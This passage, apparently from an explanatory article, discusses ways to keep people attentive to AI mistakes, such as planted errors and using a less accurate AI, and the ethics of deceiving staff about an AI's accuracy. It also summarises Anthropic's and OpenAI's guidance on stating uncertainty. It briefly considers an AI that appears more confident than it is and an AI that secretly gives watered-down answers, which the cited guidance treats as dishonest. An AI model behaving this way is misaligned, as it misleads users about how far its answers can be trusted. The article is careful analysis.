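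The method has drawbacks that depend on the job. An employer needs cases with known answers, which are easy to make for baggage screening but scarce in hiring. Staff spend time on cases that don't matter, and may learn to recognise the fakes instead of the AI's real mistakes. A planted error in a live medical record could harm someone if the software failed to withdraw it in time, so a hospital would be safer using old cases during training.

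### Using a less accurate AI on purpose

Deliberately choosing a worse AI has an advantage over most of these designs because it requires no new screen, bonus or second person. The recruiters with the 75% accurate AI did spend longer on each application. In Athey and colleagues' model, an employer also gains under some conditions by limiting the AI's quality.

But a less accurate AI makes people more careful by giving them more mistakes to catch. The 75% AI gave ten more wrong recommendations per hundred than the 85% AI, and recruiters had to catch nearly all of these extra mistakes to make as many correct decisions as with the 85% AI. They may have managed it, though the small difference in correct decisions could easily be chance. If they had accepted the weaker AI's right and wrong recommendations at the same rates as the stronger one's, they would have made two or three fewer correct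 decisions per hundred.

The benefit therefore depends on people staying alert every day, but the AI makes the extra errors regardless. The people least able to catch those errors may be harmed most. For example, less experienced recruiters seemed to make slightly more correct decisions with the 85% accurate AI than with the less accurate one, although the study included few of them.

The other designs keep the more accurate AI. When a second person settles disagreements, each extra point of AI accuracy improves the final decisions. Selective automation directs people's effort to cases where the AI's confidence is low, and coarsening the AI's advice hides detail without adding errors. The recruiters' instructions varied with the AI's accuracy, so a cautious description of the 85% AI might have produced the same extra attention.

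An employer can use a weaker AI honestly by telling people how often it is right, as Dell'Acqua did, so that they can decide how much to rely on it. Secretly adding errors, or describing an AI as less accurate than it is, takes that decision away from them. In Dell'Acqua's model, the employer gains at the expense of a recruiter who underestimates the AI.

Deception can also improve decisions by making people rely on an AI more. Vodrahalli and colleagues (2022), cited in *OmniMechanism Design for Human-AI Collaboration with Impressionable Minds* (Gao, Pang and colleagues, 2026), found that people's final answers improved when the AI appeared more confident than it really was, apparently because they had been giving its advice too little weight. An employer who accepts one kind of deception because it works has no obvious reason to refuse the other. Staff who discover either kind will have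 good reason to doubt every figure they see afterwards.

Being open with staff doesn't resolve the problem for other people affected by their decisions. A job applicant whom a recruiter rejects because of wrong advice hasn't agreed to this, and would have a much stronger complaint if the employer had turned down a more accurate system to keep its recruiters attentive. Planted errors avoid this problem because the software withdraws them. Staff can also know that tests occur without knowing which cases are tests.

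### What AI developers' guidelines say

Anthropic's and OpenAI's published guidelines for model behaviour both favour stating uncertainty openly over silently adjusting the quality of answers. Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026, says Claude should be calibrated and transparent about its confidence. It also treats delivering a watered-down result while pretending otherwise as dishonest. Under that rule, a company could still honestly offer a smaller, weaker model, but Claude should not secretly give worse answers to keep users alert.

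The constitution says people may rely on Claude in ways they would endorse on reflection. Someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, while someone who has said they want to improve their skills needs a different kind of help. The constitution also says that people's trust in AI should depend on whether the AI is reliable, which is close to appropriate reliance.

The 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec rank five outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. They tell the model to express uncertainty when doing so would or should affect what the user does. A section OpenAI added in October 2025 discourages emotional reliance on the model, which is a different problem from accepting a wrong recommendation.

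The ranking treats giving no answer as better than giving a hedged wrong one. This fits the film experiments, where people with a chatbot almost stopped saying "I don't know" and mostly gave wrong answers instead. But a model can follow the ranking only as well as it can predict its own errors. If it hedges on right and wrong answers alike, users will probably become more sceptical of both, as Bo and colleagues' participants did when they saw highlighted words.

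The Model Spec also recommends ordinary language over percentages unless the user asks for numbers. This loses some detail, but perhaps not much that is useful. The fact-checkers in Agarwal and colleagues' experiment did about equally well whether they saw the AI's exact estimate or one of only three levels.
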